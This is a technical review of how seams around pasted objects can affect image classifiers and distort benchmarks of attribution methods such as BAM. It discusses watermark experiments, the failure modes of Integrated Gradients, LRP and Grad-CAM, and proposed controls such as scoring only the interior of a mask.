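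The seam is only one possible cause of the 13.9-point loss. The automatic tool may have cut off part of the object, although Xiao and colleagues removed the worst cutouts from the test set by hand. The light on the object may not match the new background, and the patch over the object that was there before may be visible. Some of the loss may also be a real effect of the background. "Dog" covers 116 ImageNet classes, so a sled dog moved from snow to a sofa still has a background from a "dog" image but has lost a useful clue. A rim of the old background around the object could also help the classifier and offset part of the loss.

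Pasting an object back onto its own surroundings better isolates the effect of the border. Li's test, described in the first section, did this, and most classifiers gave nearly the same number of correct answers. This suggests most of the 13.9-point loss in Mixed-Same came from something other than the border, although the two tests used different images and masks.

A much larger recent test supports this for one question. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on 953,862 composites, ranking object classes by how much they differ from the class that originally appeared in each background. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by about 14 points on average from the closest matches to the most distant. The seam could have caused this drop if mismatched pairs also had harsher borders, for example because a fish differs more in colour from a living room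 than from a reef.

Bersch and colleagues tested whether harsher borders explain why accuracy falls as mismatch increases. They rebuilt 30,000 composites, measured the jumps in brightness and colour across each object's edge, and estimated the decline in accuracy with and without adjusting for these measurements. Both estimates controlled for the object's size and position and for how hard each background and cutout was in general. Accuracy fell by 0.585 percentage points per 100 ranks of mismatch without the border adjustment and by 0.583 with it, so harsher borders do not explain the trend. They could still lower accuracy by a similar amount at every level of mismatch, and Bersch and colleagues warn that this may account for part of the accuracy gap between composites and original photographs.

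The same models also classified objects on plain black, plain white and random noise backgrounds. Their average accuracy was nearly the same on all three, even though a border that is barely visible against black can be obvious against white. If the contrast at an object's edge strongly affected these classifiers, their accuracy should have differed more.

### Object classifiers trained on composites

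BAM's classifiers differ because every image in their last round of training was a composite with a seam. By the condition above, detecting the presence of a seam would not have improved their accuracy. Xiao and colleagues similarly trained a network only on Mixed-Rand images. It correctly classified 71.5% of new Mixed-Rand images and 73.2% of the originals, which have no seam. If it had needed the seam to find or recognise the object, it should have done worse on the originals. However, the originals also show the whole object in a natural setting, which could have offset a small loss from the missing seam.

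Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, trained ImageNet classifiers on composites and tested them on ordinary photographs. For one network they added improvements to the training images one at a time:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Composites with hard edges | 68.7% |
| The same, mixed with unedited photographs | 81.2% |
| The same mix, with softened edges | 81.3% |

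Softening the edges added only 0.1 points, but the training data already included unedited photographs, so many of the objects in it had no seam. The result doesn't show what softening would do for a classifier trained only on composites, as BAM's classifiers were in their second round. The 12.5 points gained from unedited photographs can't be attributed to the missing seams either, because those photographs also show objects at their usual size and in their usual places.

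Nauen and colleagues ran one test with composites alone, on a smaller set of images. When they enlarged the masks so that each object kept some of its original background, accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. When they shrank the masks, accuracy dropped quickly. So for training a classifier, a rim of old background seems fairly harmless, and cutting off part of the object, such as a leg or an ear, is worse.

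A seam that appears in every image can still carry information through its shape, because it follows the object's outline. Two versions of ImageNet-9 roughly indicate how much an outline helps a network classify an image. Xiao and colleagues blacked out the object along its outline in one version, leaving a silhouette, and blacked out the whole rectangle around it in the other. The network trained on Mixed-Rand got 26.7% right with silhouettes, though it had never seen one in training, and 15.3% with rectangles. Guessing gives 11.1%. A network trained on silhouettes reached 70.9%, compared with 54.3% for one trained and tested on rectangles. Both of those networks could also use the background, so the outline accounts only for the difference between their scores.

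Even a rectangle reveals the object's size. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a background, still classified about 23% of images correctly with the object removed, and the Mixed-Rand network classified about 15% correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the removed region, since insects and vehicles tend to fill different amounts of a photograph. Size is a weaker cue in a benchmark like BAM, which scales every object to a similar size, but the object's proportions remain.

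BAM's object classifier can legitimately use an object's outline, since shape is part of what makes a dog look like a dog. But pasting can make the outline easier to see. A black dog on a dark carpet has a faint outline in an ordinary photograph, but a clear one when it is pasted there with a hard mask that leaves a pale rim. The classifier may then use the border more than it would in ordinary photographs. The border's appearance can also vary with the label. If most of the dogs were cut from photographs taken on lawns and most of the backpacks from photographs of city streets, a green rim predicts "dog" regardless of the object's shape.

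Seams are less useful to BAM's scene classifier because BAM balances its objects across scenes, so neither a seam nor its outline predicts the scene. The graded version lacks this balance. If only bamboo forests have dogs and the other scenes have nothing pasted in, any seam predicts "bamboo forest". Removing the dogs lowered accuracy on bamboo forests, but it also removed the seams, so we can't tell from the drop whether the classifier was using the dogs or the seams.

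## Do attribution maps highlight pasted things that the model does not use?

Attribution maps often highlight a conspicuous mark on an image even when the mark didn't predict the label during training. The most direct evidence is a watermark experiment in *Feature salience*, by Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe. Showing that these maps are wrong is harder, because a classifier can respond to a mark that doesn't help it predict the label.

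### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. Over the upper part of some images they laid a translucent logo with lettering, which lightened the pixels beneath it. They then trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions:

- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
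- Balanced: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it predicted nothing.
- No watermark: none of the training images had it.

They trained 25 networks for each condition and tested them on all three kinds of data. The score is AUROC, which was also used for the face-forgery detectors. Here it measures how well a network ranks dogs above cats.

| Training condition | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No-watermark test data |
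|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they used it. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three kinds of data. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark more importance for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

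The experiment covered five methods. Two are Integrated Gradients, described in the first section, and Gradient SHAP, a randomised variant of it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each step among the inputs that contributed. The experiment used two versions, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, the second of which treats positive and negative contributions differently. Deconvolution, like Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values on the backward pass.

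For each map, Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = (average importance of a watermark pixel) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole image)

A value of 2 means that watermark pixels received twice the average importance. These are the averages for cat images with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | No-watermark networks |
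|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |

On the same images without the watermark, the area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Adding the watermark raised the area's importance for every method and every kind of network. Values were only slightly higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones, and they were highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

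Clark and colleagues summarise this with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method. The confounded and balanced networks differed in whether the watermark had predicted the label in training, and this difference explained only 2% or 3%.

The low figure understates the effect of training, because half of the test images in the calculation had no watermark to highlight. For LRP-αβ on cat images, average importance after confounded and balanced training was 2.11 and 1.77 with the watermark, and 1.01 and 0.99 without it. Training explains only about 3% of the variation among those four averages, even before counting differences between individual images. On images with the watermark, importance was 19% higher when the watermark was useful for prediction than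 when it was not. But most of the increase over unmarked images was present even when the watermark predicted nothing.

### Reversing the colours

These results could have a different explanation in each condition. The confounded networks used the watermark, the balanced ones may have learned to compensate for it, and it was new to the rest. Clark and colleagues ran another test that is harder to explain this way. They trained new networks on the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new confounded networks relied on the watermark about as much as before, falling from 92.2% to 78.2% on balanced test data.

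With the colours reversed, adding the watermark lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε assigned to its area. Integrated Gradients also assigned the area less importance for the confounded and balanced networks. So these methods reduced the importance of the area when it contained a watermark that the confounded networks depended on. I give this result more weight than the R² figures because the watermark's role in training was the same and only the numerical encoding changed.

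Deconvolution and LRP-αβ generally still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to large pixel values. Clark and colleagues also applied a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no neural network. Its RIW on marked cat images was 1.79, close to the values for several attribution methods. The published example maps look alike too, but similar averages don't prove that the maps match pixel by pixel.

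A second study used lightness as the confound, without adding any edges. Clark and colleagues stored 30,000 COCO photographs of animals or vehicles as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 96.8% on similar data and 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the label.

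Darkening was as good a clue as lightening, so a method that reflects the network's use of lightness should treat the two alike. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of altered picture, and only for the networks that had learned to use lightness.

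### Why bright pixels attract importance

A linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, shows how this can happen. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives each pixel the score

w · (x − baseline)

where w is the pixel's weight and x its brightness. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have weights of +0.1 and −0.1, both have the same brightness, and the baseline is black, or 0.

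| | Brightness 0.2 | Brightness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the pixel with weight +0.1 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Score of the pixel with weight −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Combined effect on the output | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The pair has no effect on the output in either case, but its importance is 4.5 times higher when it is bright. Reversing the colours changes a brightness of 0.9 to 0.1 and lowers the total to 0.02. A white baseline gives the same 0.02, so a tester can change which parts of a picture look important just by choosing a different baseline.

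The problem comes from dropping the signs. With their signs, the two scores add up to 0, which is the pair's true effect. Keeping only positive scores doesn't help, because it gives 0.02 and 0.09, the same ratio as before. A tester can avoid the error by summing the signed scores over the region before dropping the sign. But this can hide real effects. If a dog's head pushes the output up and its body pushes it down by the same amount, the dog's total is zero even though the model responds strongly to both parts.

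Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP all multiply gradients by pixel brightness or by its difference from a baseline. LRP-ε behaves similarly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that several methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, are equivalent on a linear model, so switching between them would not solve the problem for such a model.

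The multiplication lets Integrated Gradients account for the whole change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the plain gradient is 0, although moving from the baseline of 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get 1.

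### Why edges attract importance

Edges can stand out even in a plain gradient map. Suppose a network subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, discards negative results and adds up the rest. For the row 80, 80, 200, 200, the output is 120. The gradient is −1 at the pixel just before the jump, +1 at the pixel just after it, and 0 at the others. A jump of a single brightness level would give the same gradient, so a faint seam could show up as strongly as a harsh one.

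*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a network with one 3-by-3 filter. Flat areas all activate the filter's outputs in the same pattern, while edges produce a different one. In such a small network the edge does drive the output, so the map is correct. A larger network might add the response at one border of an object and subtract it at the other. Both borders would then be visible in the map, but their effects on the output would cancel.

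Another problem with Guided Backpropagation is that it can roughly reproduce the input image, whichever label the user asks about. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved this for a simple network with random weights. A filter sends a signal back only where it matched the image, and Guided Backpropagation then removes the negative signals. What remains is an average of the matching filters, which looks like the image. The plain gradient keeps both signs, so the random filters cancel into noise. Deconvolution also partly recovers the image if the network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. The watermark networks used max-pooling, but their weights were trained, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

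Researchers were already arguing over how much of a map comes from the image. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note about that paper that, for Integrated Gradients, the similarity came from dropping the signs of the scores and counting black pixels in the analysis. Black pixels score zero by construction when the baseline is black, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit.

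Without the black pixels, the unsigned maps of trained and random networks still had a rank correlation of about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly got about the same figure by multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Their reply defends Integrated Gradients, but it also shows how much two unsigned maps can agree just because they come from the same picture.

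In the later *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained recognisable after they randomised several layers, although the signs of the attribution values were scrambled. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

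*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) re-examined this result in terms of cause and effect. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the revised test places the features for each class in separate parts of the image, and Guided Backpropagation passes it. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the model on every task.

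### Do the plain gradient and Grad-CAM do better?

In theory, the plain gradient should be less affected by brightness. For the two pixels with weights of +0.1 and −0.1, the absolute values of its scores add up to 0.2 at any brightness. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by pixel brightness either, so a bright mark affects its map only if the mark changes the features in the last convolutional layer. The watermark experiment included neither method, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

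Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, added marks such as watermarks and blur to bird photographs with randomly assigned labels, so only the mark predicted the label. They also varied the mark's visibility. Only SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution from many combinations of regions, consistently gave the mark more importance as it became more visible, and it did so only for watermarks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM showed no consistent trend, which supports the theory. But all of these networks relied on the mark, so the experiment can't show how often a method highlights a mark that the network does not use.

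Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this more directly. They added tags to X-rays and dog photographs and ran the images through networks that didn't rely on the tags. They confirmed this by checking that adding a tag moved fewer than 10% of images into any one class. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps.

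| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A lower score is better here, because the networks were not relying on the tag. The plain gradient did no better than Integrated Gradients overall. On the dog photographs, its maps matched the tag slightly better for networks that didn't rely on it (0.76) than for networks that did (0.71). The scores may be somewhat inflated, since they compare whole maps and the ideal map is blank almost everywhere. A tag could also have changed a network's output without changing its answer, in which case some importance on the tag would be correct.

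The same study included networks that relied on a blurred background. All the methods had trouble showing this, so besides highlighting conspicuous features that a model ignores, they can miss an inconspicuous one that it uses. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may help to detect unknown shortcuts. They could do so even if every map highlights the tag, as long as the maps differ between models that rely on it and models that don't.

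### When the model does respond to the mark

A model can respond to a mark even if it learned nothing about it in training, and high importance on the mark is then correct. The networks trained without watermarks in *Feature salience* did respond, and their AUROC fell from 89.8% on unmarked test data to 84.7% on confounded test data. Most of the marked images showed dogs, so a watermark that made the networks favour "dog" would have raised the score. It seems to have made them favour "cat" instead. At least some of the importance their maps gave the watermark was therefore correct, though we can't tell how much from these scores. An ImageNet classifier that has never seen a composite could likewise respond to a seam.

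The balanced networks are a harder case. The watermark hardly affected their accuracy, but they may have used it as a suppressor variable, which is a feature that says nothing about the label by itself but helps the model to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example with two measurements:

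x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

Let the signal be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a model receive two measurements, x₁, which is the signal plus noise, and x₂, which is the noise alone. If the noise is 3, a dog gives the measurements 4 and 3, and a cat gives 2 and 3. The model x₁ − x₂ returns +1 for the dog and −1 for the cat, for any amount of noise. On its own, x₂ doesn't distinguish dogs from cats, but the model needs it to remove the noise. The plain gradient is +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two measurements look equally important. A network could treat a translucent watermark the same way, estimating how much the mark lightens the wall and subtracting that amount from the fur.

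Whether importance on x₂ is an error depends on how importance is defined. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label, which x₂ isn't, so they would count it as a false positive. Pasted-object benchmarks test whether the pixels affect the model's output, and by that definition the importance is correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the first definition and calls methods that highlight such features, including LRP and gradient-based methods, "suppressor attributors".

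Some methods are designed not to highlight suppressors. One, Pattern, scores a feature by how closely it varies with the model's output, which gives x₂ a score of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended this idea to non-linear models and reported fewer false positives by the first standard. Such a method can leave out pixels that the model needs, so it is risky for a tester who wants to know which pixels the model used.

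*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice. Suppressors can't explain the whole watermark result, because the maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without it, which had no chance to learn to cancel it. Suppression also doesn't obviously explain why reversing the colours turns extra importance into reduced importance.

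A pasted dog could be a suppressor too. A scene classifier might mistake pale fur for dry corn unless it used the dog's outline to discount the fur. The classifier would then depend on the outline even though dogs appear equally often in every type of scene.

### From watermarks to pasted objects

A pasted object differs from the watermark in ways that could change the size and even the direction of the error. The watermark was light, full of thin strokes, and covered about 12% of the picture. A pasted dog is opaque, hides the scene behind it and may be dark. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would tend to exaggerate the importance of a white dog and understate that of a black one. The next section discusses Yang and Kim's test of a dog that had no function for the classifier.

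The experiment in *Feature salience* also used one fairly small type of network and ran the attribution methods at their default settings. An earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), suggests that the problem is not confined to one design. It tested many methods on three types of network and found that popular methods often did no better than edge detectors. Methods that cover parts of the image and measure the change in output, such as occlusion, may behave differently. Covering both pixels of the cancelling pair at once would correctly give them no importance, but covering also adds new edges to the image.

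There is less evidence for transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers. They also warn that transformers which process an image in separate windows can produce artifacts along the window borders in some attribution maps. Their benchmark didn't include planted marks with a known role in training, so it doesn't test whether transformer maps exaggerate a useless watermark. So far, nobody appears to have published a reply to the 2026 watermark study or repeated it on transformers.

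## How can a seam distort a benchmark's scores, and which controls would show it?

A seam can make an attribution method fail two of BAM's three metrics even if the method gives the pasted object itself little importance. In the third metric, the seam appears on both sides of the comparison, so its effect partly cancels. BAM doesn't separate the seam from the object, so its published results don't show how often seams cause these failures.

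### Checking BAM's classifiers

In *BIM* (2019), an early version of the BAM paper, Yang and Kim checked their classifiers before testing any attribution method. Each classifier stayed accurate when they removed the part of the picture that didn't matter to its task.

In the later version, Yang and Kim also report that removing the object raised the scene classifier's confidence in 86.7% of cases, but the paper's table lists 79.5% for the scene classifier and 86.7% for the object classifier. By either figure, the pasted object usually lowered the scene classifier's confidence. The object may have hidden a useful part of the scene, or the classifier may have responded to the object or its seam.

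These changes in confidence were mostly tiny. Yang and Kim compared the outputs with and without the object using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For images where the scene classifier's answer stayed the same, the median divergence was about 0.00000008. But the scores used to compute the probabilities can change even when the probabilities barely do. Suppose there are two labels, and pasting a dog cuts the right label's lead in score from 20 to 16. The right label's probability is above 99.9999% in both cases, and the divergence is still below 0.000001. Attribution methods usually explain the score rather than the probability, so a map that shows some effect of the dog could be correct.

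### The three metrics

All three metrics use the average attribution inside the object's mask:

g(f, x) = Σ M · e(f, x) / Σ M

Here e(f, x) is the attribution map for classifier f and image x, and M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Yang and Kim count only positive attributions because they wanted to catch false positives.

The model contrast score (MCS) compares the two classifiers on composites:

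MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier)

G is the average of g over the images that a classifier gets right. The dog matters more to the object classifier, so a higher contrast is better. Because the contrast is a difference, a method can't do well by giving every pixel a score of zero. In a graded version, Yang and Kim replace the object classifier with scene classifiers that differ in how useful the dog is as a clue. They then check whether the contrast follows how much accuracy each classifier loses when the dog is removed.

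The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of images for which

g(f, composite) < g(f, bare scene)

The comparison uses the same region in both images. That region contains a dog in the composite and a patch of bedroom in the bare scene. The dog should get less importance than the bedroom it covers.

The input independence rate (IIR) uses a dog that has almost no effect on the classifier's output. Yang and Kim start with an ordinary dog patch and adjust its pixels to find a change δ to the image x that minimises

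‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R

The first term keeps the output nearly the same. The second rewards a large change to the pixels, which stops the dog from fading away, and η sets the strength of that reward. R discourages impossible pixel values and changes outside the mask. The metric is then the share of images for which

|g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < 10%

Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold by eye, because larger changes were usually visible in the maps. They expect the attribution to stay the same here rather than to be low, since nothing in the classifier's training would teach it to ignore this dog. In the later version of the paper, the classifier had trained on scenes with nothing pasted in.

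### Which methods did well

Grad-CAM and TCAV both had high model contrast scores. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept such as "dog" without drawing a map. In the graded test, TCAV's scores matched the loss of accuracy most closely, and Grad-CAM's were nearly as close. The other methods' scores changed much less. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges in every map, regardless of how useful the dog was to the classifier.

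Grad-CAM and the plain gradient made the fewest errors on input dependence. On input independence, all the methods except these two failed in over 80% of cases. Yang and Kim describe these failures as cases where a method treats a functionless dog as important, although a fall in attribution of more than 10% also counts as a failure. Yang and Kim suggest that methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, reflect the visible change in the picture even though the output stays the same.

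The model contrast scores come from 10,000 images, but the other two metrics used only 100 each. With 100 images, a true rate of 80% could easily be measured as anything from 72% to 88%, so small differences between methods mean little. The gap in input independence between the exceptions and the other methods is more convincing than the exact ranking.

The plain gradient did well on these two metrics but poorly on model contrast, possibly because its maps change little whatever the tester changes. For a linear model, the plain gradient is the same for every image and would pass the input independence test every time. Passing that test therefore doesn't prove that a map shows what the model uses. Grad-CAM's results are stronger because it also distinguished between the two classifiers.

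Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, enlarged BAM to 80 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, and used versions of model contrast and input dependence alongside other tests. No method did best on every metric, but Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. RISE covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, used BAM's images without its paired scores. They judged by eye whether each map highlighted the object for an object classifier and the scene for a scene classifier.

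### Where the seam enters

The average attribution of a pasted region combines its outline and its interior:

g = s · outline + (1 − s) · interior

where s is the outline's share of the region's pixels. In a square object 90 pixels wide, a ring 2 pixels wide along the inside of the border covers about 9% of the region. A dog's legs and ears give it a longer outline, so its share would be higher.

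In model contrast, both classifiers receive the same composite. Suppose the interior averages 0.5 for the object classifier and 0.3 for the scene classifier, the outline makes up 10% of the region, and the method gives the outline 1.0 in both maps. The regional averages are then 0.55 and 0.37, a contrast of 0.18. The interior alone would give 0.20, so the seam cancels except for a small dilution.

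The outline's effect cancels less fully if its attribution differs between the two maps. If the outline averages only 0.6 in the scene classifier's map, that map's regional average is 0.33 and the contrast rises to 0.22. The higher score may reflect the object classifier's legitimate use of the dog's shape, or just an outline that pasting made clearer.

Input dependence compares a composite that has a seam with a bare scene that has none. Here is an invented example for the scene classifier:

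| Part of the image | Share of the region | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the pasted dog | 10% | 1.0 |
| Interior of the pasted dog | 90% | 0.333 |
| Whole pasted region | 100% | 0.40 |
| Same region of the bare scene | 100% | 0.35 |

The method fails because 0.40 is higher than 0.35. If attribution is even across the bare region, the method would pass on the interior alone, because 0.333 is below 0.35. A dimmer outline would still make the method fail if its average were above about 0.50, or one and a half times the interior's.

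Input independence has the same imbalance, because only the image with the dog patch has the patch's border. With the same numbers, attribution rises by 14% over the whole region, which fails the 10% threshold, but falls by 5% in the interior, which passes.

Counting only positive attributions can make the seam's effect larger, because positive and negative responses on opposite sides of the dog can no longer cancel. But the mask leaves out part of the seam. *XRAI* (2019), which introduced a method for scoring whole image regions, notes that attributions on the two sides of a thin edge are often related, so the pixels just outside the mask may be highlighted too. BAM's metrics don't count those pixels.

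A seam can also help a method pass. Suppose a tester divides each map by its highest score, and the outline in the example has an average and a maximum of 2.0 instead of 1.0. Division then lowers the regional average from 0.50 to 0.25. If the bare scene's highest score is 1, its average stays at 0.35, which is now higher than the regional average, so the method passes because of the seam.

The pasted object's interior can also distort scores, even when the outline is excluded. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no importance, so it would pass the input dependence test for a black dog pasted over almost any patch of bedroom, whatever the classifier uses.

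### Is the map wrong, or does the model respond to the seam?

A bright outline around the pasted object may mean that the attribution map is wrong or that the classifier responds to the seam. Input dependence gives the same result in both cases.

An attribution map could plausibly highlight a seam because the attribution method picks out edges or because the network itself responds to the seam. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps resemble an edge detector's output, but networks can also respond to artificial edges. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) reports that edits with sharp colour contrasts trigger unusual network behaviour more easily than blurring does.

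In the input independence test, the model is less likely to be really responding to the dog patch's border, because Yang and Kim adjusted all the patch's pixels together, including the border, to leave the output nearly unchanged. However, this only limits the patch's total effect. The border could raise a score while the fur lowers it by the same amount, and a map of positive attributions would then show the border but not the fur.

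When a map highlights the seam, it matters to someone choosing a method whether the map is wrong or the classifier is responding to the seam. A method that highlights the seam wrongly may also exaggerate strong edges in ordinary photographs. But if the classifier does respond to the seam, the method has found a real weakness in the classifier, and a person who rejects it for highlighting the seam is rejecting it for a correct result.

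### Scoring the interior separately

The simplest control is to shrink the mask by a few pixels after making the map, then score only the pixels still inside it. This excludes the outline from the average without changing the image or the classifier. The tester has to use the same smaller region in the bare scene so that both averages cover the same pixels. No published attribution test appears to have used this control.

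*Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026) compares models' outlines of features in electron-diffraction images with outlines drawn by people. Shrinking one person's outlines by 5 pixels raised the overlap score from 0.406 to 0.448 but left only 61.5% of the area inside them. For another set of outlines, any shrinking lowered the score. The study kept the original outlines as its main standard instead of choosing the shrinking width that scored best. An attribution test should likewise fix the width in advance or report results for several widths.

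The outline's score is still worth reporting, because scoring only the interior would miss a method that wrongly highlights the seam. Scoring only the interior can also remove thin parts of the object, since trimming 4 pixels from each side of a leg 8 pixels wide leaves nothing. But the outline's score is not enough on its own. *Boundary IoU* (2021) introduced a measure for the band near an object's border, and warns that a disc and a ring can match perfectly on it despite having different interiors.

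This control works poorly for Grad-CAM. Each cell of its grid can cover 32 by 32 pixels, so trimming 3 pixels can't separate the border from the interior. A seam can also change the network's response to nearby fur, which affects attribution inside the smaller region.

### Pasting an object back where it came from

A tester can cut a dog out of its photograph and paste it back in the same place. The dog and its setting stay the same, so a change in the map must come from the processing. But a perfect copy doesn't create a seam. If the object and the scene come from the same photograph F, the compositing equation gives

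M · F + (1 − M) · F = F

for any mask, hard or soft. The tester has to add the kinds of mismatch that real composites have, for example by changing the dog's brightness or resizing it.

Li's check, described in the first section, changed the images only slightly. The re-pasted image differed from the original through the blending and one extra crop and resize of the surroundings, so the small changes in accuracy are weak evidence about the effect of harsh seams. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. One classifier, PoolFormer-S24, lost 15 correct answers and gained 22. The net change of 7 was within Li's limit of 8, but 53 of the 800 predicted labels had changed. An attribution test should compare the scores for each image, not just the total number of correct answers.

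*On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) describes a stronger version for training object detectors. The experimenters enlarged objects by 20% to 50%, changed their colours slightly and blended them back over the originals. Detectors trained this way averaged 51.6 points across five kinds of object. The paper lists an average of 48.7 for ordinary training, but the five scores in its table average 50.7, so the gain was probably about 1 point, not 3. Detectors trained on objects moved to unrelated backgrounds averaged only 33.9. These results suggest that the seams did little harm in training, but the experiment didn't include attribution maps, and using this control to test attribution methods remains a proposal.

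### Pasting a dog-shaped piece of another scene

A tester could keep the seam but remove the dog by cutting a dog-shaped piece from one bedroom image and pasting it into another. If the scene classifier's attribution map highlights the piece's border as strongly as a pasted dog's, the dog's fur and face can't be the reason. The piece should come from the same type of scene, because a dog-shaped piece of corn field would give the classifier evidence for the wrong scene. ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same images apply the same idea to whole backgrounds.

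The pasted piece still has a dog's outline, so turning the mask upside down or using an oval would help separate the effect of that shape from the effect of having any border. The tester should also match the change in brightness across the border to that in the original composites, since two bedrooms may blend more easily than a white dog and a dark carpet.

This exact control is a proposal, but a published test of attribution methods has used borrowed shapes. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, blurred the pixels that a method ranked as important and measured the loss of accuracy. Some of this loss comes from hiding useful information and some from artifacts of the blurring. To estimate the loss from artifacts, they repeated the test with masks made for other images and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed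 mask has similar shapes but contains almost no information about which pixels matter in the new image.

Let F be the loss from blurring the most important pixels first, and U the loss from blurring the least important first. F′ and U′ are the same losses with borrowed masks. These masks should hide about equal amounts of information in either order, so F′ − U′ estimates the difference in editing damage. The editing damage in U can't be larger than U itself, which gives

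editing damage in F ≤ U + (F′ − U′)

For example, if F is 0.30, U is 0.05, F′ is 0.12 and U′ is 0.10, at most 0.07 of the loss comes from the edit and at least 0.23 comes from hiding information. The estimate assumes that, on average, the same shapes do equal damage in different images. In Brocki and Chung's experiment on ResNet-50, the possible damage was small enough for them to rank the four methods they tested.

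### Changing only the blending

A tester can also change the border from hard to soft while keeping the object, its position, the scene and the classifier fixed. If attribution on the object falls but the classifier's score doesn't, the method was probably reacting to the seam. If both change, the attribution map may be correct.

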